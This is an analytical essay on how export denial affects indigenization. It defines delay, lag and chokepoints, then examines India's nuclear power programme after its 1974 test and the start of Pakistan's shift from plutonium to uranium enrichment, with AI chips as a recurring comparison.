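# Technology denial and indigenization in India, Pakistan and China's AI chip industry

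## What technology denial is and how its effect is measured

Technology denial is refusing to sell, license or service a technology so that another state gets it later, in smaller quantities or not at all. Governments have practised it for more than two centuries. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the first industrial revolution, and from 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from communist countries through a committee called CoCom. India and Pakistan faced refusals over their nuclear programmes from the 1970s. India later faced them over rocket engines and supercomputers, and China now faces them over AI chips and the machines used to make them.

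In each of these cases, the question is whether refusal slowed the target state, pushed it to build its own technology, or did both. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment argued in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that controls rarely stop a determined state but raise its costs and buy time. The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, describes a "boomerang effect", in which refusal gives the target a reason to build rival industries that later erode the refusing state's advantage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sees both effects in China. Its paper *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls limit access to frontier technology in the short term but spur a more urgent push for autonomy. Both effects probably occur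 in most cases, so judging a refusal requires estimating the size of each. A state benefits from refusal if it loses six months and gains an industry, but not if it loses fifteen years and ends up with an expensive substitute.

Indigenization is the replacement of foreign equipment, parts and know-how with domestic ones. It can be partial, so it should be measured by what the country still imports. A factory that assembles its own machines from imported motors and lenses, for example, has indigenized the assembly and little else. A country can also indigenize without first being denied technology. The Center for a New American Security's *To Protect America's Edge, Focus on Tech Indigenization* (2020) treats "indigenizing foreign technology" as one part of a broad Chinese strategy for technological leadership.

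A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers make and that a buyer cannot replace quickly. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) use "chokepoint effect" for a state's power to limit or penalise others' use of an economic network hub that it controls. They focus on payment systems and the internet, and exclude ordinary commodities with many sellers. Chinese leaders also use the word "chokepoint" to describe China's position. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied a series of articles on chokepoints that a Chinese state newspaper ran in 2018. The most acute chokepoints were high-end electronic components and special steel alloys, where one or a few companies in the United States or other democracies dominated supply. The most advanced logic chips are also a chokepoint. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), only TSMC of Taiwan,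 Samsung and Intel made chips finer than the 7-nanometre generation in 2023.

Even when a technology has few sellers, denial can fail if one of them is willing to supply it. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) therefore sorts denial efforts by how much of the supply chain the refusing states control and how well they cooperate. It rates nuclear technology high on both, and supercomputers high on control but low on cooperation. These ratings are based on Goswami's judgement rather than measured.

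### What exporters withhold, and under which rules

A state can get the fissile material a nuclear weapon needs in two ways. It can run uranium fuel in a reactor, which turns part of the uranium into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Or it can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, usually with gas centrifuges.

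An AI chip combines several products in one housing. The processor die, a piece of silicon at most a few centimetres across, carries the transistors that do the arithmetic. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) prints many dies at once on a round wafer, and the share that work is the yield. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers, sits beside the die and feeds it data. Packaging joins the die and memory on a common base with very fine wiring. All of this takes specialised machines, above all for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns, but a factory can get finer lines from them by multipatterning, or printing a single layer in several passes, which costs more and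 causes more defects. A shortage of any one of these things limits how many AI chips a country can make.

Exporting states rely mainly on four sets of rules:

- The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which the main nuclear exporters formed after India's 1974 test, set common conditions for nuclear sales. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, lists among the early ones a promise from the buyer's government not to use the goods for nuclear explosions, and restraint by sellers over enrichment and reprocessing.
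- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement among exporters since 1987, restricts sales of missiles and of the parts and know-how for them, which can catch space rockets as well.
- The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations. As Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, explain, anyone who exports regulated items to a listed firm needs US government permission and may not get it.
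- The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US licensing to certain goods made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment. A foundry in Taiwan may need Washington's permission to supply a Chinese customer.

The reach of the Entity List is unsettled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export control office, wrote a rule that extends the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the rule for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027.

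### What a refused state can do

A state facing technology denial has six options: abandon the project, wait, switch to another technical route, find another supplier, stockpile before restrictions take effect, or build the technology domestically. Most states in the record tried several at once.

States that refuse to supply a technology usually hope the denied state will abandon its programme, and sometimes it does. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that refusals had probably helped slow the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes until both countries were ready to join the non-proliferation regime. A denied state can also wait, which makes sense where the technology is spreading anyway. Goswami points out that today's most advanced technology may be widely available within a few years. A third response is to switch to a different technical route. Pakistan turned from plutonium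 to enriched uranium, and South Africa devised an enrichment method that relied less on imports, though it still had clandestine foreign help.

When a country denied technology looks for another supplier, its alliances can change, or appear to change, as a result. The Takshashila Institution argues that the American embargo of 1950 pushed China toward the Soviet Union, which then supplied 156 major industrial projects. But China had signed its treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950, months before its entry into the Korean War prompted the embargo, so much of that help might have come anyway.

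Export controls still hinder a buyer when they are only partly enforced, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The buyer has to find an unscrupulous seller, who may have only small quantities to offer and may not provide spare parts or servicing. The buyer may also have to use costlier production methods, and if anyone discovers one deal, the exporting states learn about the whole programme.

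Stockpiling has been prominent in the chip case. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* describes a surge of Chinese equipment purchases before US controls took effect, with ASML's sales to China up 64.8% in a year. Some of those machines then sat idle. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that in July 2024 the heads of two equipment makers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Anyone who measures a control by imports in its first year or two will therefore find that it had no effect, or the opposite of the intended one.

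The effect of technology denial on domestic industry is difficult to judge because denial both helps and hurts local suppliers. CSET found that many Chinese firms bought high-end components abroad because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Denial removes that option, which gives local suppliers customers they could not otherwise have won. But it also cuts those suppliers off from foreign companies they could learn from. Until October 2022, according to CSIS, foreign companies could generally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers, and foreign equipment makers helped Chinese chip factories install, repair and troubleshoot advanced machines.

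Fear of being denied technology can be enough to start indigenization. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC faced no significant US controls, but it and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production.

### Delay and lag

Lag is how far a state is behind the leader at a given date, whatever the cause. It can be calculated from the dates of both states' products. Delay is how much later a state reached a capability because of denial. Nobody can observe when the state would have reached it without denial, so delay is always an estimate.

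Suppose a firm is five years behind the leader when denial begins and six years behind a decade later. Its lag is then six years, because in year 10 it makes what the leader made in year 4. Its delay is how many years earlier it would have reached that level with open supply. The table shows how much the delay depends on the path the firm would have taken without denial, assuming its gap to the leader would have changed at a steady rate.

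| Where the firm would have stood in year 10 with open supply | When it would have reached its actual year-10 level | Delay from denial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years behind | Year 9 | 1 year |
| 2 years behind | About year 7 | About 3 years |
| 8 years behind | About year 13 | About minus 3 years: denial sped it up |

A six-year lag is consistent with denial having caused a small delay, a large delay, or a gain. A gain is plausible because a firm that can buy good foreign machines may never learn to do without them.

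People often confuse the size of a technology gap with the effect of denial on it. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said that Chinese technology was "years behind" America's and that "export controls are working". *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes her remarks as typical of one side of the debate. But Chinese chipmaking was also years behind before the controls, so the gap alone doesn't show that they worked. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a narrowing gap that the controls failed, when it might have narrowed faster without them.

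### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the cost and delay that export controls impose were "probably impossible to quantify, or even to estimate qualitatively". The Cold War record gives little reason to disagree. The American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* finds little hard evidence of how US controls affected the Soviet Union, although the CIA had strong reason to look for it.

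Some sources still make confident judgments about whether technology denial worked. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls Britain's textile restrictions wholly unsuccessful at keeping the machines from American and European rivals. The economist Eichengreen argues in *Will US Export Restrictions Work?* that US controls only briefly delayed France's hydrogen bomb, which France tested in 1968. The technology undisputedly arrived in both cases, but that alone does not show how many years the restrictions delayed it.

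There are better ways to estimate what would have happened without denial, though each has a flaw. One is to look at what the state was planning before the denial began. CSIS notes that a 2006 Chinese science plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and that a 2015 roadmap set a target of domestic EUV machines before 2030. Both came before April 2018, when US controls on the telecoms firm ZTE began the current round of denial. Some of China's domestic substitution is therefore not a result of denial. But plans don't show what China would have achieved without the controls, and it has missed targets of this sort.

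Another way to measure the effect of denial is to compare industries. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the US placed no export controls on those machines. This weakens the claim that denial is what drives a country to build its own technology. It does not show that China would have had the same success in chipmaking tools if they had been freely available, because those tools are far more complex. CSIS offers the comparison as a warning against assuming too easily what would have happened without controls.

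The most careful attempt to measure the effect of technology denial uses a control group. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them, so Liu and colleagues could compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods dropped from the list. Imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55.4% relative to their earlier level, so other suppliers did not fill the gap. Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Among their domestic suppliers, patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

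This is good evidence for "both", and the strongest available evidence that refusal pushes firms to innovate. But it doesn't show that the delay is shorter, because patents and research budgets measure effort, and a firm can file 41% more patents and still make worse products than if it had kept importing. Officials also chose which goods to spare based on military usefulness, the size of US exports and availability elsewhere, so the spared goods were not a random sample. CSIS similarly argues that the chip controls plainly increased China's desire for domestic equipment, but that desire alone is not enough to speed up indigenization.

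### Four yardsticks

Even a perfect estimate of delay must specify what was delayed. Four measures apply to every case: the date of first success, the quantity produced, the quality compared with the leader's, and the remaining foreign content.

Judging denial by a programme's first success can give a different result from judging it by the quantity produced. A first success requires one working example, which a team can make by hand, at any price, with smuggled parts. Producing in quantity requires factories, adequate manufacturing yields and a steady supply of inputs. The Office of Technology Assessment found it easy to imagine that South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons, would have built dozens without export controls. If so, denial greatly limited the size of South Africa's arsenal, whatever its effect on the first weapon.

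How far Chinese chipmakers trail Nvidia depends on whether one compares individual chips or production capacity. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* rates Nvidia's H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C in computing performance and memory. The same paper puts the production capacity of Chinese makers such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects that it will fall to 2.2% in 2027.

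Quality also varies by stage of the supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents two assessments of China that could both be true. In one, its chip manufacturing is "generations behind" in areas such as EUV lithography, while in the other, its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs and its AI models are within months of American ones.

Foreign content is harder to measure than it sounds. CSIS calculates that Chinese firms supplied 9.6% by value of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein puts the share at 15%. Stockpiling makes either estimate harder to interpret, because a rush to buy foreign machines lowers the domestic share even while domestic toolmakers are growing.

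Which measure matters most depends on what the refusing states wanted. As Goswami rightly notes, their aims have ranged from permanent denial to a few years' delay that brings the other side to the negotiating table. With nuclear weapons, the date matters a great deal. If Iraq had built a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990, the war that followed would have been very different. Quantity deserves more weight for AI chips, because a large data centre needs tens of thousands of them and one working chip changes almost nothing. CNAS identifies another aim, prolonging a rival's dependence on foreign technology. By that standard, controls have failed against a state that reaches a capability ten years late but entirely with its own equipment, even though they were very effective at delaying it.

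## India's nuclear programme after the 1974 test

India set off its first nuclear explosion on May 18, 1974, and called it peaceful. Its main suppliers withdrew their help over the next few years, and most nuclear trade with India remained blocked until 2008. In that time India learned to build its own power reactors, but it built far fewer than it had promised. Analysts disagree about how much of the shortfall technology denial caused.

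### What India had received by 1974

India would have indigenized some of its nuclear technology even without denial, because it wanted to make its own long before other countries refused to sell it any. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the programme, presented a plan in 1954 to use India's small uranium reserves to start a fuel cycle that would eventually run on thorium, which India has in abundance. Tellis (2024) explains in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India* that India welcomed foreign help because it would build domestic capabilities and so reduce India's dependence later.

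The plutonium for India's 1974 explosion came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied and that started up in 1960. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. According to the National Security Archive, the agreement included only minimal safeguards, which are the inspections and accounts that show whether nuclear material has stayed in civilian use. India also had foreign assistance with its reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Mumbai.

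The American company General Electric built two power reactors at Tarapur, on India's west coast, which began operating in 1969 and needed enriched uranium. In 1963 Canada agreed to sell India a 200-megawatt (MW) reactor for Rajasthan, modelled on Canada's Douglas Point plant. *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canada's reactor sales, points out that India was buying an unproven design, since Douglas Point did not enter service until 1967.

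In 1964 India adopted the Canadian-type pressurised heavy water reactor (PHWR) for its own programme. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* gives three reasons: a PHWR needs no enrichment, uses less natural uranium than the Tarapur type, and holds its fuel in pressure tubes instead of a single heavy steel vessel that Indian industry could not yet make. This choice, made ten years before the test, left India much less exposed when its suppliers withdrew.

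### What suppliers withdrew

Canada stopped helping with the Rajasthan reactors after the test. It formally ended nuclear cooperation after talks on tighter safeguards failed, according to David Martin, who has researched Canada's reactor exports. The first Rajasthan reactor was already running, but India had to finish the second largely by itself.

The United States continued to fuel Tarapur for some years, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required buyers to accept "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear sites, and India refused. The World Nuclear Association lists France and China as Tarapur's suppliers in the 1980s and 1990s, and Russia since 2001. Russia declined to send more fuel in late 2004, out of deference to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), but agreed to resume in March 2006. American refusal alone could not close Tarapur, because several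 states could enrich uranium and at least one was usually willing to sell it.

The NSG did not become an effective barrier until long after it was founded. Stewart, working from British archives, traces the idea to a discussion between Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, and his planning staff on July 31, 1974. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to take part. Several of them wanted to require full-scope safeguards for every sale, but France refused. The group published its guidelines in 1978 without that condition and did not meet again until 1991. By then inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme and France was moving to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1992 the members adopted the full-scope rule, with an exception for existing contracts.

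The World Nuclear Association says India was largely excluded from nuclear trade for 34 years. India did buy little in that time, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines barred nearly all new sales to it only for the last 16 years, from 1992. Until then, a member could sell India a reactor if safeguards covered that reactor. The Soviet Union agreed to do so in 1988, when it signed a contract for two 1,000 MW units at Kudankulam, in the far south. The project stalled when the Soviet Union collapsed, but Russia revived it in 1998 and construction began in 2002, while the bar on new sales was in force.

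### Building the reactors at home

The core of a PHWR is the calandria, a tank of heavy water crossed by horizontal tubes that hold the fuel. To build one without Canada's help, India needed domestic supplies of heavy water, uranium fuel, zirconium-alloy tubes, control instruments and large steel components. The Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the programme, set up its own plants for heavy water, fuel, zirconium parts and controls, and trained Indian companies to make most of the rest.

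The construction times of the two Rajasthan reactors give a rough measure of the delay caused by Canada's departure. According to *Nuclear Power Generation* (2002), a report by the Lok Sabha Standing Committee on Energy in India's Parliament, construction of the first began in 1964 and of the second in 1967. The first entered commercial operation in December 1973, after about nine years, and the second in April 1981, after about fourteen. The five-year difference is the closest thing in the record to a direct estimate of the delay. It may be too low, because a second unit normally goes up faster than the first, or too high, because India had problems of its own that a Canadian presence would not have solved.

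India built its next two reactors at Madras. The government had approved them in 1967 and 1971, so India had decided to build them itself before any supplier withdrew. They began commercial operation in 1984 and 1986 with nearly 90% domestic content. At Narora, in northern India, engineers adopted a standardised 220 MW design with double containment, and the first unit entered service in 1991.

| First unit of the pair to run | Government approval | Commercial operation | Time taken | Cost of the pair: first estimate and final (crore rupees) |
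|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras 1 | December 1967 | January 1984 | 16 years | |
| Narora 1 | 1974 | January 1991 | 16 to 17 years | 210; about 800 |
| Kakrapar 1 | July 1981 | May 1993 | 12 years | 383; 1,400 |
| Kaiga 2 | 1986 | March 2000 | about 14 years | 699; about 2,200 |
| Kaiga 3 | May 2001 | May 2007 | 6 years | |

The costs come from a guest article by Rajendra Srivastav in Businessworld. A crore is ten million. All three pairs cost at least three times the first estimate, though the figures are not adjusted for inflation, which was considerable over such long periods.

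India then enlarged the design, building two 540 MW reactors at Tarapur. Tarapur 4 began supplying power in 2005 and Tarapur 3 in 2006. Tarapur 4 started its chain reaction five years after the first concrete was poured, seven months ahead of schedule. The first four reactors of the 700 MW version were due by 2017, but Kakrapar 3 joined the grid only in January 2021, Kakrapar 4 in February 2024 and Rajasthan 7 in March 2025. In June 2026 the World Nuclear Association still listed Rajasthan 8 as under construction.

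The timing suggests that sanctions did not cause most of the delay. India's fastest construction, at Kaiga 3 and Tarapur 4, happened while the NSG's full rule was in force, and its 700 MW reactors fell years behind schedule after the rule had been lifted for India. Until the mid-1990s, the capacity factor of India's reactors (the share of full output that a plant delivers) was among the lowest in the world, which the World Nuclear Association attributes to the country's isolation. But it rose from 60% in 1995 to 85% in 2001–02, although the isolation had not changed.

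A defender of the programme could reply that denial had slowed India's learning, and that by 2001 the learning was complete. This reply has some merit. Kaiga 3 also had a head start, because the department had bought its calandria, steam generators and other slow-to-make parts years earlier. But if learning is the explanation, the effect of denial faded with time, so denial cannot equally explain the delays of 1980 and 2020.

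Judged by foreign content, indigenization had succeeded by 2002, when imports made up only about 10% of a new PHWR. The parliamentary committee described these imports as proprietary parts and special materials that India could not make or found cheaper to buy.

### Heavy water and uranium

India's domestic reactors also needed domestic inputs, and the country ran short of two of them at different times, first heavy water. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Helpers* notes that all of India's heavy water plants followed foreign designs and that foreign suppliers helped build several of them. It also reports that a German broker smuggled at least 130 tons of heavy water to India for reactors outside safeguards, which suggests that the domestic plants were not meeting demand.

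India eventually solved this problem, and by 2008 it had stockpiled enough heavy water for the reactors it planned through 2020. But domestic heavy water was expensive. *Heavy subsidies in heavy water* (2007) estimates that the plant at Manuguru spent significantly more making heavy water than it charged the reactors for it, even under assumptions very favourable to the plant, which made the reactors' electricity look cheaper than it was.

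A uranium shortage later cut the output of reactors that had been running well. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008) found that their average capacity factor fell from 80% in 2002–03 to 50% in 2007–08 for lack of fuel. It estimated the lost electricity at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, worth Rs 5,986 crore.

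India had enough uranium in the ground for the reactors it was operating. It had identified 107,268 tonnes, slightly more than 10,000 MW of PHWRs would use over 40 years, but it had only 3,580 MW. About a third of the uranium was uneconomic to mine, which left too little for 10,000 MW but enough for the existing reactors. The auditor blamed the 2007 shortage on poor planning. The mill could process about a quarter less ore than the mines could produce, so 93,472 tonnes of ore were waiting to be processed in March 2007, and work on three better deposits was years behind schedule.

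Frontline's *Fuel crisis* (2009) reports that one of the department's own committees predicted in August 2000 that uranium might run short from 2003–04. The department still sought approval for four more reactors. It later said it had done so deliberately, to preserve skills and factories. Frontline adds that the government had underfunded mining in the 1990s, so the department was not solely at fault.

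The planning failure led to a shortage only because denial had closed the uranium market to India. A country with normal access would have imported uranium while it fixed its mines. Denial did its clearest damage three decades after the test, when India had already replaced nearly all of the foreign machinery, and it did so through a raw material that India mined at home.

### How much of the shortfall came from denial

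In 1954 Bhabha said that India would have 8,000 MW of nuclear power by 1980. It had 640 MW in 1980, according to *A Blueprint of Uncertainties* (2011). India passed 8,000 MW with Kakrapar 4 in February 2024, 44 years late, and Rajasthan 7 raised the total to about 8,900 MW in 2025. Tellis gives a lower total of 7,425 MW for October 2024, which appears to leave out Kakrapar 4.

India missed its first target by 7,360 MW, but that gap is a poor measure of delay because the target was unrealistic even with open supply. By the end of 1974 the government had approved eight power reactors, with a combined design capacity of about 1,740 MW. If Canada had stayed and India had finished all eight by 1980, it would still have had less than a quarter of the capacity Bhabha promised. Given how long the earlier reactors took, any ordered after the test would not have been finished by then. Denial can therefore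 explain at most about 1,100 MW of the gap.

India missed its next big target mainly for lack of money. In 1984, with the Madras plant running, the department planned to reach 10,000 MW by 2000. Frontline's *Thwarted nuclear ambitions* (2000) reports that the department cut the goal to 5,700 MW in 1990 and to 3,720 MW in 1994, and that India ended the century with 2,720 MW. For the five-year plan that began in 1992, the department asked for Rs 14,400 crore, but the government approved Rs 4,119 crore. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also led to longer safety reviews.

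In the same period the department bought equipment and materials for ten reactors that it had not started building. The state auditor found more than Rs 1,000 crore worth of it lying unused at various sites, so these reactors were not held up by a supplier's refusal to sell parts. The delay also raised their cost. The estimate for Tarapur 3 and 4 rose from Rs 2,428 crore in 1991 to Rs 6,421 crore in 1997, before construction had started, and interest made up Rs 1,580 crore of the new figure.

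When the parliamentary committee asked about the slow growth, the department cited the time it had needed to develop technology at home under "restrictive controls" and inadequate funds. Its defenders usually stress the controls. Tellis finds "much truth" in that defence, but thinks it undermines the popular claim that the programme was always self-reliant. He also attributes the slow growth to the high initial cost of reactors, the difficulty of acquiring land, design and quality faults that engineers discovered during or after construction, and the habit of ordering one or two reactors at a time, which kept component makers from achieving economies of scale.

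M. V. Ramana, a physicist and long-standing critic of the programme, gives sanctions much less weight. Gupta and Ramana (2019), in *A Decade After the Nuclear Deal*, argue that the targets never had any substance and that the atomic energy establishment announced them to stay relevant to politicians. They also point out that when growth remained slow after 2008, the establishment blamed a new outside cause, the law on liability for nuclear accidents. Both sides have a stake in the question, since the department gains from blaming causes abroad and Gupta and Ramana regard nuclear power as a failed energy source everywhere.

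The hardest question is whether the lack of money was itself a result of denial. If isolation raised the cost of Indian reactors, it also gave governments a reason not to fund them. Ramana, D'Sa and Reddy (2005), in *Economics of Nuclear Power from Heavy Water Reactors*, compared two of the department's reactors with a recent coal plant and found coal cheaper under realistic assumptions about the cost of capital. But foreign supply might not have closed that gap. The government approved two Russian reactors at Kudankulam for Rs 13,171 crore, but they eventually cost more than Rs 20,000 crore. The first entered commercial operation six years late, after public protests and late delivery of Russian equipment and documents.

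The first three power reactors India bought abroad also performed poorly. Operators cut the capacity of the two Tarapur units from 210 to 160 MW each, and that of Rajasthan 1, which had cracks in its end shield, to 100 MW. If foreign supply had stayed open, India would have had more reactors in the 1980s, but some would have performed poorly.

On this evidence, denial delayed Rajasthan 2 by perhaps five years and Madras and Narora by an uncertain number of years, and it greatly reduced India's nuclear output during the fuel shortage. It explains little of the retreat from the 10,000 MW target and almost none of the delay since 2008. Tellis's list of causes fits the record better than the department's defence or an account that leaves out sanctions.

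### The weapons

Technology denial came too late to prevent an Indian bomb because it was a response to the 1974 test. By then India had an unsafeguarded reactor, CIRUS, that made plutonium and a plant to separate it, and its suppliers could not take either back. CIRUS ran until 2010. India also copied the Rajasthan design in power reactors that it kept outside safeguards. The NSG's rules applied to new exports and did not cover plutonium that India made in its own reactors with its own uranium.

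Suppliers saw the danger before the 1974 test. The National Security Archive's documents show that Canada was "unsettled" in 1968 by signs that India might be developing a nuclear device, and that India insisted on its right to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. Refusing to supply India then might still have affected the power programme more than the weapon, because the CIRUS reactor had been running since 1960.

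India did not test again until May 1998. Politics explains much of that 24-year gap, so it cannot all be attributed to export controls. The Bharatiya Janata Party campaigned on a promise of nuclear tests, according to The Quint's *How BJP Came to Power 20 Yrs Ago*. It took office in March 1998 and tested within two months. A programme still waiting for foreign equipment could hardly have moved so fast. Earlier governments may have held back partly because they feared new penalties. If so, the threat of further denial restrained India more than the denial already in place.

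### The 2008 waiver

The United States, which had led the effort to isolate India, later worked to end that isolation. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek changes to American law and international rules to allow full civil nuclear trade. Gupta and Ramana attribute the change to Bush's wish to enlist India against China. India agreed in return to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and to put the civilian sites under international safeguards. In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the full-scope rule without requiring it to join the NPT or give up its weapons.

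Singh presented the agreement to Parliament as a way to get reactors. He recalled that when he was a civil servant in the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission had set a target of 10,000 MW, and admitted that India still had less than 3,000 MW. Gupta and Ramana identify the shortage of uranium as a second motive, which officials mentioned less often.

The waiver eased the fuel shortage almost at once. Rajasthan 5, which India had placed under safeguards, started up in November 2009 on Russian uranium. Kaiga 4, a reactor of the same 220 MW type, stayed outside safeguards, so it could not use imported fuel. It started a year later and reached the grid about 30 months behind its original schedule because of the uranium shortage. By July 2017, according to the World Nuclear Association, 14 safeguarded reactors were running at full rated capacity on imported uranium. Some of the recovery would have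 happened anyway, because a new uranium mill at Turamdih began to relieve the shortage after 2008.

Indian officials had spoken of importing 40,000 MW of foreign reactor capacity, but ten years later India had built none of it. Suppliers objected to a 2010 law that could make them pay for accidents, local people resisted giving up their land, and the American and French designs on offer were running far over budget elsewhere. India turned back to its own design and in 2017 approved ten more 700 MW pressurised heavy-water reactors. The government now wants 100,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 2047, and in December 2025 it replaced the liability law and opened the industry to private companies.

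Comparing fuel and reactor imports after foreign suppliers ended their refusal to sell in 2008 gives the best available evidence of what India had lost through denial. India was short of uranium, so it benefited promptly from being able to import fuel. Reactor purchases still faced obstacles of money, land and liability. The comparison is limited, because the foreign reactors on offer in 2008 were not the ones India might have bought in 1980, when it had much less experience of its own.

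When the refusing states reversed their policy, they also gave up their attempt to make nuclear trade with India conditional on full inspection. India obtained the trade while keeping eight power reactors outside safeguards. Imported uranium for the civilian reactors leaves more of India's own uranium for those eight. In July 2010 the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament complained that the exemption had not required strong new commitments from India, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Nuclear Chronology* (2011). Canada, whose reactor had supplied the plutonium for the 1974 test, had signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement with India the month before.

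## Pakistan's change of route from plutonium to enriched uranium

India already had a working reactor and a plant to separate plutonium when its suppliers withdrew. Pakistan had one power reactor, under international inspection, and a deal with France for a separation plant that was mostly unbuilt. By the end of 1978, Canada had stopped supporting the reactor and France had cancelled the plant. Pakistan could still make weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s because it had begun work on enrichment before the plutonium route closed.

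### The Karachi reactor and the French plant

Canadian General Electric built KANUPP, a 137 MW pressurized heavy-water reactor in Karachi that started up in 1971. India's 1974 nuclear test led Canada to ask both Pakistan and India to accept stricter safeguards. The talks with Pakistan failed, according to CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, and Canada ended cooperation in December 1976. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Karachi / KANUPP* lists fuel, heavy water and spare parts among the supplies that stopped.

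Pakistani engineers loaded the first home-made fuel in July 1980, three and a half years after the cut-off. *Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP*, by Salim, Ahmed and Butt, reports that the core did not consist entirely of home-made fuel until August 1990. The fuel plant needed uranium, so Pakistan also had to find, mine and refine its own.

The reactor ran poorly, with a lifetime capacity factor of 28.5% according to World Construction Network, a trade publication, which blames the embargo for hampering it for more than a decade. But India's Rajasthan 1, of similar age and design, did slightly worse. Canada had left both plants, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the embargo from the faults of an early design.

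The cut-off reduced Pakistan's electricity supply but probably did little to delay the plutonium effort. Inspectors were accounting for KANUPP's spent fuel, and Pakistan could not have used it for weapons without cheating or breaking its agreements. Learning to make the fuel may even have helped the effort later, because the reactor that produced Pakistan's plutonium also used heavy water.

France's withdrawal mattered more. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India, and in 1973 he opened talks with a French firm about a reprocessing plant. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show that in December 1975 American analysts estimated Pakistan could have a plutonium device as early as 1978 if it had access to such a plant.

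The Ford and Carter administrations pressed France and Pakistan to drop the deal. France first proposed altering the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium unusable in a weapon. General Muhammad Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, refused, and the French government concluded that he wanted a bomb. Pakistan announced the cancellation in August 1978. American pressure evidently contributed, but Zia's refusal gave France its own reason to withdraw.

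Pakistan then tried to finish the plant, at Chashma in Punjab, by itself. A French official told American diplomats that Pakistan had approached possible suppliers in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. The attempt failed. The National Security Archive (2011) cites a description of the site as an "empty shell" that stayed that way for decades. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Milestones, 1955-2009* reports that the plant was reportedly nearing completion only in 2007.

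In an April 1978 study, the CIA suggested that Pakistan might need five years, until about 1983, to build a crude reprocessing plant without France. Pakistan's reactor at Khushab, its first plutonium producer outside safeguards, reportedly started in April 1998. The first reports of Pakistan separating plutonium from Khushab's fuel date from June 2000, about 17 years after the CIA thought a plant might be ready.

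France's cancellation explains only part of the 17 years. During the 1970s Pakistan had also obtained Belgian and French technology for a smaller plant, New Labs in Rawalpindi, which eventually processed Khushab's fuel. But for most of the period Pakistan had no reactor whose spent fuel was exempt from inspection, and suppliers that followed the NSG's guidelines would not sell it one. Pakistan also needed plutonium less once it could enrich uranium, and the FAS overview of its programme says it pursued plutonium production only in the 1990s. A delay of a decade or more is a reasonable estimate, but it includes some years in which Pakistan put little effort into plutonium.

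### Why enrichment was already under way

Pakistan began working on uranium enrichment before France closed the plutonium route, so the closure doesn't explain the switch. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for an Amsterdam engineering company that served Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. He stole centrifuge plans, returned to Pakistan and in 1976 took charge of a new laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Khan claimed that Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, and Washington learned of France's final decision in late May.

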